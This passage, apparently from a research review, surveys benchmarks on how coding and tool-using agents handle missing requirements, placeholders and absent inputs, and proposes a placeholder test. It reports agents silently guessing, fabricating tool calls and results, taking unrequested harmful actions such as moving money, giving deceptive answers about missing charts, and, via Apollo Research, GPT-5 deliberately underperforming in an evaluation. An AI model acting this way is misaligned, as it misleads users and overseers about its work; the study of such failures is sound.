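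Among the older models, Claude Opus 4.6 gained 14 points and Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 15. Scale Labs doesn't explain these gains, but both models predate the benchmark's release, so something in the test has probably changed, such as the instructions, the number of steps an agent may take, the judging model's list of accepted phrasings or the tasks themselves.

Models that already resolved about half of the blockers gained between 11 and 15 points, while those that resolved a quarter or fewer hardly changed. A judging model that accepted more of the agents' questions would produce this pattern, because a few extra answers would let an agent that is already close finish many more tasks but would barely help one that rarely asks. A larger step budget might have the same effect. New instructions that pushed every agent to ask seem a less likely explanation, since they would probably have helped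 the agents that rarely ask as well. This is only an inference from eight models, and several changes may have happened together.

Comparing models within the December ranking is fairer than comparing the paper's 24% with December's 80%, which would be misleading whatever the cause of the difference. Scale Labs says all models in the December ranking had the same tools and step limits, and the best score there is about 41 points above Claude Opus 4.6's. A few entries are less comparable. For instance, Cognition's Devin ran in its own harness, and its wider margin of error is consistent with a test on only the 200 public tasks.

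A gain of 41 points probably includes a real improvement in asking. Since the tasks are nearly impossible without the answers, an agent can't reach 80% through better programming alone. By the earlier calculation, it would need to resolve roughly 80% of the blockers in each attempt, while Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 49% in the paper. But some newer models didn't improve. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 35.33, no better than the two versions before it, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 32.33, below GPT-5.5. AI developers may have started to train for this skill specifically, and such training worked in an experiment in the original paper.

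Familiarity with the tasks is another possible explanation. Scale has published 200 of the 300 tasks, so developers could train on them, deliberately or by accident. If Muse Wonder had solved every public task, it would still have needed to solve 39 of the 100 private ones to reach its total, which is about Claude Opus 4.6's overall rate. There is no evidence that Muse Wonder was trained on the public tasks, but the combined score can't rule it out. Separate results for the private tasks would help. Meta bought a 49% stake in Scale AI in 2025, which is a good reason for an outside group to repeat the test.

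Pass@3 gives the agent three attempts and counts the best one, so even if the gain is entirely real, an agent that scores 80 may get fewer than four out of five incomplete tickets right on a single attempt. Muse Wonder's single-attempt success rate could be anywhere from 27% to 80%, depending on how its successes are spread. A team that deploys the invoicing service gets one attempt, and if the agent guessed the payout account, the finished configuration won't show that it was a guess.

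## Other experiments with incomplete coding tasks

HiL-Bench doesn't show whether an agent would refrain from asking questions when a ticket is complete, but other researchers have tested this. They have also studied which missing details agents overlook and how well agents build a whole program from a short brief. The tasks in these experiments don't mark where details are missing.

### Asking about the wrong tickets

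*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) started with 500 real GitHub issues from SWE-bench Verified, which human reviewers had judged clear enough to solve. GPT-4o wrote a shorter version of each issue, keeping the technical terms but dropping most of the detail. An agent in the OpenHands harness received one of the two versions and could ask a simulated user questions. Ideally, it would ask only when given the short version.

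The researchers tried three prompts. The neutral one said the agent could ask if anything was unclear, the moderate one told it to check carefully that it had all the information it needed, and the strong one said that asking was critical to success. In the table, "needless" is the share of complete issues where the model asked anyway, and "missed" is the share of incomplete issues where it didn't ask.

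| Model | Neutral: needless | Neutral: missed | Moderate: needless | Moderate: missed | Strong: needless | Strong: missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8% | 44% | 10% | 42% | 3% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0% | 81% | 24% | 9% | 36% | 10% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 0% | 97% | 2% | 90% | 6% | 66% |
| Deepseek-v2 | 30% | 31% | 8% | 83% | 4% | 94% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 46% | 57% | 95% | 9% | 93% | 6% |
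| Qwen 3 Coder | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

Only Claude Sonnet 4 made fewer mistakes of both kinds under the strong prompt. Llama went from asking more or less at random to asking about nearly everything. Deepseek asked less as the prompt encouraged questions more strongly, and Qwen never asked at all. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the rates are out of date. But a team that tells its agent to ask more should check what happens on complete tickets, because the same instruction had opposite effects on different models.

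The test also used equal numbers of complete and incomplete issues, which makes unnecessary questions look less common than they would be if most issues were complete. If only 10 of a team's 100 tickets were incomplete, then at the rates for the strong prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 would ask about 8 of those 10 and about 3 of the 90 complete ones. Claude Sonnet 3.5 would ask about 9 of the 10 and about 32 of the 90, so nearly four in five of the tickets it asked about would be complete.

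The study's headline result, that interaction improved performance by up to 74%, comes from a separate experiment in which the prompt required agents to ask questions. The gain is relative, so it would turn a success rate of 20% into about 35%. GPT-4o played the user. It had the full issue and the list of files that needed changes, answered only from those, and otherwise said that it didn't have the information. With its help, Claude Sonnet 4 did 89% as well as it did with the full issue, while Deepseek managed 59% and Llama 54%. Even Qwen, which never asked when it had the choice, asked the user about six questions per issue. The 74% therefore measures how much the answers help an agent that has to ask for them. An agent free to choose whether to ask would gain less, and Qwen would have gained nothing.

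Agents can also ask unnecessary questions about issues that really are incomplete. Deepseek and Llama asked the user which files to change on about 30% of issues, although they could have found the files by searching. The two Claude Sonnet models usually explored the code first and then asked about four questions, mostly about how the software should behave. Deepseek often asked about implementation details that the person who reported the issue wouldn't know.

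One possible remedy is to have one agent detect missing information and another write the code. Edwards and Schuster (2026) tested this in *Ask or Assume?*, using another shortened version of SWE-bench Verified. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 in OpenHands, their system solved 69.4% of the tasks, compared with 61.2% for a single agent, and nearly matched agents with full instructions.

Edwards and Schuster describe the system's uncertainty as well calibrated because it saved its questions for the more complex issues. That is encouraging, but it only shows that the system asks less on easy incomplete tasks, not whether it asks unnecessary questions on complete ones.

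There is also some evidence that the approach from *Ask or Assume?* asks too few questions. *CONTRA* (2026) presents a rival method that first looks widely for possible questions and then filters out those that aren't needed. The paper tests several methods on ClarifyCodeBench, a set of programming problems with unclear requirements, using agents built on four models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with up to five questions allowed per problem. According to *CONTRA*, the *Ask or Assume?* approach often misses necessary questions because it relies on the model to decide whether to ask. The new method had the best balance of precision and recall with all four models. Its developers chose the comparison, so an independent test would be more convincing. Still, the earlier approach's good judgement about GitHub issues may not carry over to other kinds of task.

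### The details agents overlook

An agent may understand what a ticket is for and still miss a detail that the code depends on. In *SWE-RPG*, Zhou, Chong and colleagues (2026) looked for such details in the original requests for 163 bug fixes and new features from 31 Python and Java projects, without deleting anything. They compared each request with the developers' discussion, the finished code and the tests to find what it left out. GPT-5.4 drafted the list of missing points, and two of the researchers reviewed every item. The average request left out 4.5 points.

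In one example, a user of the data-cleaning program OpenRefine complained that importing a file of tab-separated values removed spaces it should have kept. The request didn't mention that the import of comma-separated files had to stay the same. An agent that applied the fix to both would have changed something nobody had complained about.

Zhou and colleagues used interviews with ten experienced engineers to sort the missing points into six categories: what the software should do, business rules, technical context, interfaces with other software, code structure and naming, and the exact meaning of data. They then ran Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode with six models each, with nobody for the agents to ask. They used GPT-5.6 Sol to judge, from the record of each run, which points the agent had taken into account.

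All three agents were best at recognising the purpose and scope of a request. They did worse on interfaces, structure and data. Claude Code's lowest score was 54.2%, on code structure, while Codex covered 42.0% of the points on structure and 41.9% of those on data. In the invoicing service, a similar gap would be whether `retry_limit: 3` means three retries or three attempts in total, and an agent that got the right number from the team could still write code that stops one attempt too early.

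An agent doesn't need to ask about many of these details. A project's files show its naming conventions, and the other programs that read a field usually show what the field means. Agents would probably benefit more here from searching better than from asking better questions.

The scores depend on what an agent wrote down, though. If an agent follows a naming convention without mentioning it, the judge may have no evidence that the agent noticed it. The study's planning figures suggest that this matters. OpenCode solved 33.0% of tasks and Claude Code 32.8%, even though OpenCode had much lower coverage on every planning measure that Zhou and colleagues report for both, such as where to make the change (43.8% against 79.7%).

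The agents solved 31.5% of tasks overall. The judge attributed failure to a missed requirement in 24.5% to 46.0% of runs, depending on the pairing of agent and model, which made this the most common cause of failure for most pairings. Its labels matched human judgement in 46 of 50 cases. But its instructions were to attribute each failure to the earliest stage that went wrong, and requirements come first. If an agent missed a requirement and would also have written faulty code, the judge recorded only the missed requirement, so supplying the missing details wouldn't make all of those runs succeed.

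Li, Wu and Chang (2026), in *ClarEval*, went about it the other way, by creating gaps of known types. They took 750 short programming problems and had GPT-4o rewrite each in three ways:

- **Missing goal:** "return the sum of all even numbers" becomes a request to "process" a list.
- **Missing premise:** a request for the shortest palindrome that starts with a given string becomes a request for any palindrome that uses the string.
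- **Vague wording:** "sort" becomes "organize".

Eleven agents then talked to a scripted user. If an agent's question contained a phrase on the script's list, the user gave the stored answer. Otherwise, the user said it had no specific requirements and told the agent to "follow standard best practices".

GPT-5-Coder recovered 95% of the missing details by the end of the conversation, and Claude Opus 4.1 recovered 93%. Aider, a coding harness running GPT-5, recovered only 40%. No agent identified more than about two thirds of the missing technical details in its first reply, so a single round of questions would have missed many of them. GPT-5-Coder tended to ask several questions at once and needed an average of 1.5 turns to obtain a detail. Qwen2.5-Coder asked about one detail, waited, then noticed the next, and needed an average of 2.4 turns.

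Li, Wu and Chang conclude that vague wording is harder to handle than a missing goal or a missing premise. Their main evidence is a test in which GPT-4o wrote code without asking questions. It solved 6.7% of the vaguely worded problems, 9.8% of those without a goal and 10.4% of those without a premise, compared with 89% when everything was clarified. The large drop is convincing, but the ranking of the three types could easily be chance. The percentages match 11, 16 and 17 correct solutions out of 164, the number of problems in HumanEval, one of the two collections they used. That would mean the types differed by at most six problems.

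The conversations don't support the ranking either. Five of the eleven agents recovered more of the missing details on vaguely worded problems than on the other two types, and four recovered fewer. Two of *ClarEval*'s detailed tables also contain identical numbers but label them as different measures, so at least one table must be wrong.

Every problem in *ClarEval* is ambiguous, and the agents are told to ask when something is unclear. An agent that asked about everything could score well on recovering details, so these results don't show that GPT-5-Coder would refrain from asking when a task is clear.

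### Building a whole program from a short brief

An agent fixing a single issue can infer much of what the user wants from the surrounding code, but a client who commissions new software may provide only a few paragraphs. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 tasks based on real jobs from the freelance marketplace Upwork that each paid at least $4,000. The agent reads an incomplete request, inspects some starting files and questions a simulated client for as long as it likes. It must then build the software without further help. It passes a task only if the software passes every test.

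GPT-5.6 Luna plays the client and has the complete requirements. It answers the agent's questions and corrects false assumptions, but it doesn't volunteer other requirements. If the agent asks for the whole specification, the client asks which part to discuss. A second copy of the model checks each of the client's replies before the agent sees it.

Two models did the tasks under three conditions:

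| Model | No questions | Questions before coding | Complete requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

This is the clearest evidence in any of these studies that asking leads to better software, but some of the gain may be specific to the test. The private tests require certain inputs and outputs, some of which the agent has to learn from the client. A sensible program with differently named fields could fail these tests, although a real client might accept it or ask for a small change.

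GPT-6 Astra did best of the nine models in the main comparison, passing 67% of the tasks. The models tended to stop asking questions too soon. They had no limit on questions, but in typical conversations only 34% to 54% of the hidden requirements had been fully disclosed when they stopped.

Li, Wang and colleagues also let the same two models keep asking questions while they wrote the code. Luna's pass rate fell from 49% to 26% and GLM's from 39% to 13%. The researchers suggest that the agents mixed up old assumptions with new answers. Gulati and colleagues also found that late answers are less useful. These results are compatible with HiL-Bench, where agents discovered many gaps only after they had started work, because the agents in *SWE-Clar* could inspect the files before and between their questions. An agent should inspect the files first, ask next and write code last, though it can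 still ask a late question if something unexpected turns up.

*ICAE-Bench* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses even shorter briefs. It turns 480 open-source projects in 12 programming languages into vague requests of a few hundred words at most, and agents have to rebuild the programs from scratch. The agent is told that the brief is incomplete and that it should ask questions before coding, so the benchmark doesn't test whether it would notice the gaps by itself. The agent can ask up to 16 questions. DeepSeek-V3.2 simulates a user who behaves like a strict technical lead, answering only from a list of hidden requirements, covering at most three points per reply, and giving a stock response to anything else.

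Claude Opus 4.8 passed the most test cases, 38.2%, followed by GPT-5.5 with 37.2%. Depending on the model, only 1 to 13 of the 480 programs passed all their tests.

GPT-5.5 learned more of the hidden requirements than Claude Opus 4.8 (73.7% against 69.6%) but did slightly worse. Peng and colleagues conclude that recovering more requirements doesn't reliably produce better software. Their experiments on 50 of the smaller projects support this. With GLM-5.1, raising the limit from 8 questions to 16 increased the share of test cases passed from 22.9% to 37.4%. Raising it again to 24 uncovered more requirements, but the share passed fell to 34.4%. GPT-5.5 learned slightly more from the user in OpenHands than in Claude Code, but it passed only 31.5% of cases, compared with 53.3% in Claude Code.

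Even so, the models that learned more of the requirements usually built better programs. Across the six models in *ICAE-Bench*, the correlation between requirements recovered and test cases passed is about 0.95, or about 0.89 without MiniMax-M2.5, which failed almost everything. *SWE-Clar* shows a similar pattern. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 had the two best pass rates and obtained 249 and 261 hidden requirements in full, while GLM-5.3 Flash had the lowest pass rate and obtained the fewest, 172. A stronger model is probably better at both asking questions and coding, so these results don't prove that the questions made the difference.

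Together, the two studies suggest that better questions lead to better software, up to a point. Getting some answers rather than none helps a lot, but after that the agent increasingly struggles to use what it has learned. Peng and colleagues tested this by adding all the available questions and answers to the brief before the agent started. Four of the six models still did worse than with the original, well-organised specification. SpecBench, which tests how well models write specifications, is relevant because an agent that can turn scattered answers into a coherent document may lose fewer of them.

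The form of an answer can matter more than the amount of information in it. When Peng and colleagues gave GLM-5.1 some example inputs and outputs as files it could run, the share of test cases it passed rose from 37.4% to 61.8%. It could have obtained the same examples by asking, and it recovered slightly fewer requirements than before, but it could now check its work as it went along. A person answering an agent's question about the retry limit could similarly add what should happen on the fourth failure.

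### Simulated users and lucky guesses

Four of these studies use a simulated user whose rules are known in some detail. These simulated users differ most in how they respond to a question they can't or won't answer directly.

| Study | What the simulated user has | Response when it has no direct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Vijayvargiya and colleagues | The full issue and the files to change | Says it doesn't have the information |
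| Li, Wu and Chang | Stored answers linked to key phrases | Tells the agent to follow best practices |
| Li, Wang and colleagues | The complete requirements | Asks the agent to narrow a request for everything |
| Peng and colleagues | A list of hidden requirements | Gives a stock response |

All four always reply immediately and, like the simulated colleague in HiL-Bench, never get impatient with questions. Only some of the scores compensate for this by counting turns or limiting questions.

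The simulated clients' replies can also mislead agents, probably in different ways from real clients' mistakes. In a check of 200 exchanges from *ClarEval*, the script failed to recognise 5 of 89 valid questions. An agent that asked one of these received an instruction to use its own judgement, even though the question had a definite answer. In *SWE-Clar*, the checking model sent back 561 of 4,418 draft replies, about 300 of which were wrong. Without the check, at least 7% of the client's answers would have contained an error.

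More importantly, an answer always exists, because the researchers either removed it from the task or had it in their own records. None of these users would say, "We haven't decided that yet," though the one in *Ambig-SWE* comes closest when it says it lacks the information. This seriously limits what the experiments can show about TODO markers, which may stand for a decision nobody has made. In the real Upwork conversations behind *SWE-Clar*, people also explained what they wanted gradually. On average, 69% of the requirements missing from the first request came up in the first quarter of the conversation, and the rest came later.

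Deletion and rewriting create unusual gaps as well. Vijayvargiya and colleagues compared their shortened issues with real ones that reviewers had judged unclear. The real ones contained more code, error messages and links, along with half-finished sentences. An agent would have more information to work with in a real unclear issue, but the gap might also be harder to notice among the detail. *SWE-RPG* avoids this problem by using requests as people wrote them. It still found that missed requirements were the most common cause of failure, which makes the other results more believable.

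Finished code can pass tests because of a lucky guess. Qwen 3 Coder sometimes filled in missing details correctly from what it already knew, possibly because it had seen the same projects in training, and *Ambig-SWE* counted those tasks as solved. *SWE-Clar* had a separate copy of each agent answer questions about the requirements, which gives some idea of how often code passes without a clear understanding behind it. When the answer was wrong, the code still passed the matching tests in 34% to 68% of cases, depending on the model. These passes were not necessarily all guesses, since an agent may have worked out the right behaviour while coding. When the answer was right, the code passed in 86% to 91% of cases.

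An agent can also fail a test through no fault of its own when a request is ambiguous. *TestJack* (2026), an audit of coding benchmarks, classified 29 of the 113 tasks in the DeepSWE benchmark as underspecified. In two of these that it examined closely, the agents' code passed the official tests but failed an extra test that the reference solution passed. In both cases, the request had two reasonable readings, and the extra test accepted only one.

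A pass-or-fail score also doesn't show how much harm a wrong guess would do. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) therefore records what the agent did in 69 groups of tasks about running and deploying software. The scoring separates safe successes from actions that hit the wrong target or went further than they should have. It also distinguishes agents that asked from those that refused, put the task off or returned nothing. The researchers varied how clearly the instruction identified the target and how much damage a mistake could do, then tested five setups of Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode.

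Agents acted on the wrong thing mainly because targets were unclear. Signs that a mistake could do a lot of damage only weakly affected their behavior. An agent that behaves this way with the invoicing service would be about as willing to guess the payout account as the retry limit. Whenever it guessed right, it would get full marks on a benchmark that only runs tests on the code.

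## Tests with visible blanks, dummy values and absent inputs

A software tool's description lists the arguments the agent must fill in. If a user asks for an alarm without giving a time, the request contains no placeholder, but the agent can find the gap by comparing the request with the description. That should make a missing argument easier to notice than the gaps in HiL-Bench, though harder to notice than a TODO.

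### Required arguments that nobody supplied

*The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025) tests how well models use tools. Its missing-parameters category has 200 conversations in which a scripted user asks the model to operate simulated services, such as a file system, a trading account or a travel-booking system. In one turn of each conversation, the user leaves out something the model needs. The model shouldn't use a tool in that turn, and the user supplies the value in the next one.

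For example, a user might say "Buy some Apple shares for me" and then "Make it 100". The model should buy nothing after the first message and 100 shares after the second. After each turn, BFCL compares the simulated account with the one the correct actions would have produced and checks that the expected tool results appear.

*CAREFUL-Bench* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) ran 13 models on these conversations and added a stricter score. Under this score, a model also fails if it repeats an action it should take only once, or takes a potentially harmful action that nobody requested, such as deleting data, moving money or messaging other people. The table shows five of the models. "Nothing missing" refers to the same 200 conversations with every value supplied.

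| Model | Nothing missing | Missing parameter | Missing parameter, stricter score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-xLAM-2-8B | 77.0% | 64.5% | 47.5% |
| xLAM-2-3B | 72.5% | 57.5% | 47.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 71.5% | 55.5% | 49.0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 58.0% | 42.5% | 36.5% |
| Hammer2.1-7B | 24.0% | 21.0% | 19.5% |

Claude Sonnet 5.5 failed 44.5% of the conversations with a missing parameter and 28.5% of those with nothing missing. Because it also failed for other reasons, the 44.5% is not a measure of how often it invented the value. The 16-point difference is a better estimate of the missing parameter's effect. For the other three leading models, the difference was 12.5 to 15.5 points. These estimates are still rough, because a model can correctly wait for the value and then make a mistake when it arrives.

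BFCL also doesn't check whether the model asked for the missing value. The user supplies it regardless, so a model can pass the turn by asking, by saying it can't help or by saying nothing. A model that guesses may also pass if it only looks something up, because that leaves the account unchanged. Llama-xLAM-2-8B passed 129 of the 200 conversations, yet Kovalenko and Redchych found a question in only 26 of its turns. Their software searches for question marks and phrases such as "please confirm", so it would miss a request such as "I need the number of shares".

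In the other turns, BFCL penalises questions because the scripted user never answers them, so a model that asks before paying somebody fails. Kovalenko and Redchych added a simulated user who does answer, and Claude Haiku 5.5's score on the missing-parameter conversations rose from 42.5% to 50.0%. The simulated user still doesn't answer in the turn with the missing value, so any real gain came from the model's questions in other turns.

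The stricter score is more relevant to the payout account. In the missing-parameter conversations, Llama-xLAM-2-8B took 99 potentially harmful actions that nobody had requested, and Hammer2.1-7B took 152. When these count as failures, Claude Sonnet 5.5 moves slightly ahead of Llama-xLAM-2-8B. A team that chose an agent by BFCL's official score could therefore pick the one more likely to move money without permission.

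In *When2Call*, Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara (2025) measured more directly how often models invent a missing argument. They took requests with a known correct tool call, picked one required argument and had another model rewrite the request without it. Their rewriting instructions ruled out phrases such as "a specific location", which would have hinted that something was missing. They then compared the probability each tested model assigned to four ready-made responses: answering directly, calling the tool with an invented value, asking for the value, and saying it couldn't help.

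The table shows results for 1,062 incomplete requests, except for the last column, which covers about 1,295 complete requests where the model should simply have called the tool.

| Model | Invents the argument | Asks for it | Asks when nothing is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 95.0% | 4.1% | 0.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 38.6% | 59.7% | 15.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 34.4% | 64.4% | 12.9% |
| xLAM 7B | 31.3% | 60.3% | 30.3% |

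Llama invented the argument almost every time. xLAM 7B did so least often, but it asked questions about nearly a third of the complete requests, which would quickly annoy a user. The larger Qwen model was only slightly better than the smaller one, although it has about ten times as many parameters.

These models date from 2024, and the ready-made response a model prefers may differ from what it would write itself. Ross and colleagues also had GPT-4o write its own responses to 300 questions, and it chose the right kind of response 61% of the time. That figure covers incomplete requests, complete requests and requests that no available tool could handle, so it doesn't show how often GPT-4o invented an argument.

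Wang, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Ask*, first examined the problems in 1,000 requests that ten volunteers wrote for 100 real tools. Among the requests with a problem, 56% lacked essential information, 17% contained an error, 15% asked for something the tool couldn't do and 11% could refer to several things. The researchers then introduced these kinds of problems into clear requests and tested eight models, first with a standard prompt and then with one that told them to check the request and ask about any problem.

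| Model | Asks the right question, standard prompt | Asks the right question, told to check |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 74% | 94% |
| GPT-4o | 52% | 90% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 24% | 54% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 0% | 78% |

These percentages are for requests with missing information, and there seem to have been only 50 of those, so small differences mean little. But o3-mini's rise from 0% to 78% is far too large to be due to chance. The model could identify the missing argument but didn't ask for it under the standard prompt. It still made the correct tool calls for 16% of the incomplete requests, presumably because some missing values were easy to guess.

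With the prompt to check, GPT-4o asked the right question 90% of the time but made all the correct calls only 58% of the time. It also asked an average of 0.62 unnecessary questions per request. Wang and colleagues report that the prompt did no harm on a separate set of clear requests, whereas similar instructions often caused needless questions in *Ambig-SWE*.

### Images, files and tools that aren't there

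Sometimes a user refers to something the agent never receives. A ticket might include the instruction "use the account number in the attached letter" with no letter attached. The word "attached" then works rather like a placeholder, because the agent can tell from it exactly what to look for.

OpenAI tested a similar situation for the GPT-5 system card (2025), a report on the model's safety. It removed all the charts from a set of questions about them and counted the responses that a grader classified as deceptive. An example would be describing the trend in a missing chart. The older model o3 gave deceptive responses 87% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5.

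OpenAI had trained GPT-5 for this situation. In some training tasks, it removed important content from the user's request and rewarded the model for reporting that it couldn't do the task. The low rate may therefore not carry over to other gaps, and an agent that reliably reports a missing image may still invent a missing retry limit. On AbstentionBench, a broader set of questions that lack information or have no answer, GPT-5 correctly abstained 53% of the time, only slightly more often than o3 at 44%.

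Newer models aren't always better at asking for missing information either. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 asked for context much less often than GPT-5.2 in conversations about health. OpenAI lists weaker questioning when information may be missing as one of GPT-5.4's main faults. The model's overall score on that test still rose from 94.5% to 96.6%, partly because it did better when it already had enough information, so a combined score can hide a decline in how a model handles missing information.

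A tool can also be absent. When OpenAI disabled browsing tools or made them return errors, GPT-5 gave deceptive answers 11% of the time, compared with 61% for o3. *AgentAM* (2026) describes an agent for tuning metal 3D printers that lost its connection to the model that makes its predictions. About 80% of its answers contained a fake tool call written out as text. In 17.5%, the agent also made up the result, such as a "spatter index of 1.41" with a confidence interval.

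A more explicit prompt made the agent more likely to disclose that no prediction model was available, but didn't stop it from guessing. It disclosed this in 80% of its answers, but 70% still included estimates. Guessing after disclosing the gap would be fine for a missing retry limit, but not for a missing payout account.

The harness can cause some of these inventions. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) found that 13 models fabricated tool use in 0% to 42.5% of their failed runs, depending on the model. In 462 of 469 failed runs where a commercial model never used a tool, the model had written its tool request and final answer in a single response. The harness accepted the answer and ended the run before the tool could respond. An open model, Qwen2.5-14B, used tools in 61% of its runs in this harness, but in 93.5% when it used its built-in tool-call format.

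A working tool can also return a blank. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) tests eight kinds of failure, including results such as `data: null`. Software commonly uses `null` to show that a field has no value, so such a result is similar to a TODO in a specification. If an agent looks up the company's payout account and receives `null`, it should report that the record is empty instead of trying to remember a plausible number.

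### Lorem ipsum and other template text

Experiments with literal placeholders are much rarer. *LLM Based Multi-Agent Generation of Semi-structured Documents from Semantic Templates* (Musumeci, Brienza and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that writes official letters by following an old letter or a template. Three agents, all based on GPT-3.5 Turbo, work on each section in turn. The first works out what the section is for, the second compares that with what the user has supplied and lists anything missing, and the third writes the text. The system asks the user for any missing information.

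In one case, the template contained only the start of "Lorem ipsum dolor sit amet". The agent replied that the missing information was "the content of the main body of the document". The agent was right, and its inference was sensible because lorem ipsum usually fills the main body of a page.

This result from an old model is encouraging, but it is a single answer, and the prompt had told the agent to look for missing information. Musumeci and colleagues had also already refined that prompt on other examples. They didn't test whether the agent would make up text when asked to finish a letter containing lorem ipsum, or whether it would keep filler text that should stay, such as in a sample page for a designer.

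Their other examples show how much the prompt mattered. At first, the agent that had to explain each section responded to "Dear Mr./Ms. (Lastname):" by starting to write a letter. When given a description of an opening paragraph, it wrote the paragraph and added new placeholders, including "[Hiring Manager's Name]". It gave a plain instruction to add a salutation only after the researchers told it to state the required action and showed it examples.

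The agent that looked for missing information had similar problems. The template contained the placeholder "Your name", and the user had already given the name John Doe. With the original prompt, the agent asked for the full name of a university, which wasn't needed to fill this blank. A stricter prompt fixed the mistake but made the agent's answer about the salutation less useful. The agent had originally said it needed the recipient's name. With the stricter prompt, it said only that the salutation was missing, which doesn't tell the user what to supply.

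An agent can also overlook a placeholder in its own instructions. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) told models to end a task by writing "finish [answer]", with their answer in the brackets. Many responses contained the word "answer" instead of an actual answer.

The researchers then told the models that they had submitted a placeholder. In 3,254 of 3,834 cases, the model replaced it with a real answer, but only 545 of those answers were correct. The prompts had encouraged a best guess, so the models weren't wrong to try, but their incorrect answers no longer looked like placeholders. A check that simply tells an agent "you left a placeholder" could likewise lead it to replace a placeholder in a configuration file with a wrong value that is harder to notice.

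None of these experiments shows what a current coding agent does with a bare TODO or an unfilled {{COMPANY_NAME}} in a live file.

### When dummy values look like a test

Dummy values may affect how an agent treats the rest of a task. An agent that sees 000000000 and lorem ipsum in the same file could reasonably suspect that it is in a demonstration, where a mistake would do no harm, and launch the service without asking. Or it could suspect that somebody is testing it and take more care than it normally would.

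AI researchers call a model's recognition that it is being tested "evaluation awareness". There is some evidence that evaluations can change what a model does. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that GPT-5 sometimes deliberately did badly in an evaluation to avoid losing capabilities that it needed for a long-term goal. That case is very different from an agent noticing a row of zeros, and no published experiment appears to have tested whether dummy values alone change a model's behavior.

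If dummy values make an agent more careful, a test full of them will make the agent look safer than it is, but if they make it careless, the test will exaggerate how often it guesses in real projects. OpenAI's rule about treating side effects as real is meant to prevent carelessness, but it doesn't show how models behave.

HiL-Bench avoids this problem by banning explicit placeholders. A test of placeholders can't do that, but it could measure the effect by changing a part of the file that is irrelevant to the decision. In the invoicing service, the payout account could be marked as missing in every run, while the footer contains lorem ipsum in half of them and an ordinary sentence in the rest. If the agent guesses the account more often when it sees lorem ipsum, the filler text has probably made the task seem less real.

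The ticket's wording should stay the same across all the tests. Apollo Research found that goals in the system prompt significantly influenced GPT-5's deceptive behaviour, so a line such as "the only thing that matters is launching today" could easily have a larger effect than the footer.

### A direct test of visible placeholders

No published benchmark appears to isolate visible placeholders, but the invoicing service example could be turned into a fairly simple one. An agent would receive the same ticket to launch the service in four versions, with the retry limit present, marked as missing, silently removed, or correctly left as a slot in a template.

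The retry limit suits this test better than the payout account because a tester can change the stakes without changing the line. In the low-stakes version, the project notes say that a retry only checks again whether a customer has opened an invoice. In the high-stakes version, each retry can send a payment a second time. Comparing a retry limit with an account number would be less informative, since an agent might guess the limit more often only because retry limits have common values.

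The table shows the best response in each case, assuming the right limit is 7 and the agent can ask a simulated colleague. If the limit is marked as missing or removed, the agent can get it only from the colleague.

| What the agent finds | Low stakes | High stakes |
|---|---|---|
| `retry_limit: 7` | Launch without asking | Launch without asking |
| `retry_limit: {{RETRY_LIMIT}}` in the live configuration | Choose a limit and report it, or ask | Ask, and wait before launching |
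| No `retry_limit` line | Choose a limit and report it, or ask | Ask, and wait before launching |
| `retry_limit: {{RETRY_LIMIT}}` in a template that the launch script fills in | Leave the slot alone and launch | Leave the slot alone and launch |

The same template variable appears in both the live configuration and the template, so to do well an agent has to work out what each file is for, rather than always replace the braces or always ask about them. The complete file can also reveal when an agent asks too much, which most of the coding benchmarks can't do.

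For scoring, *PEN-STACK* (2026) offers a useful starting point. It tests agents that plan changes to genomes, and it separates five outcomes for each required number: an unsupported claim, an estimate labelled as such, a refusal to give a number, a missing field and a response that the software can't read. A coding agent can also change files and launch things, so the placeholder test needs a slightly different list:

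- The agent uses the right limit, taken from the file or from the colleague.
- It holds the launch and reports the blank.
- It launches with a declared assumption.
- It launches with a silent guess.
- It launches with the placeholder still in the live configuration.
- It deletes the placeholder and sets no limit.
- It replaces the slot in the template.

The test should count questions separately from launches, because an agent can ask about the limit and launch before anyone replies. It should also distinguish questions about the missing limit from needless ones. A guess that happens to be correct should still count as a guess. *PEN-STACK* accepts a number only if a tool call produced it, and the placeholder test could similarly check whether the agent had read or received the limit before using it. Making 7 the right answer also reduces the chance of a correct guess, since an agent that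 guesses will more often pick 3 or 5.

The most useful result would be the difference in how often an agent silently guesses when a line is removed and when it contains a visible placeholder. Suppose the agent does so in 60% of runs when the line is missing and in 25% when it contains {{RETRY_LIMIT}}. The placeholder then prevents more than half of the silent guesses, which suggests that the agent had often failed to notice the missing line. But the agent still makes up a number in a quarter of runs despite the visible placeholder. More placeholders wouldn't fix that, but a rule about which values the agent may choose might.

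Comparing the low and high stakes would show whether the agent adjusts to the possible harm. Existing results suggest it may adjust very little. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, signs of danger had only a weak effect. Kovalenko and Redchych added labels to tool descriptions showing which tools could do lasting harm, and found no measurable change in any of the eight models they tested this way. The project notes should therefore describe the danger in plain words, and some runs could repeat the warning beside the limit.

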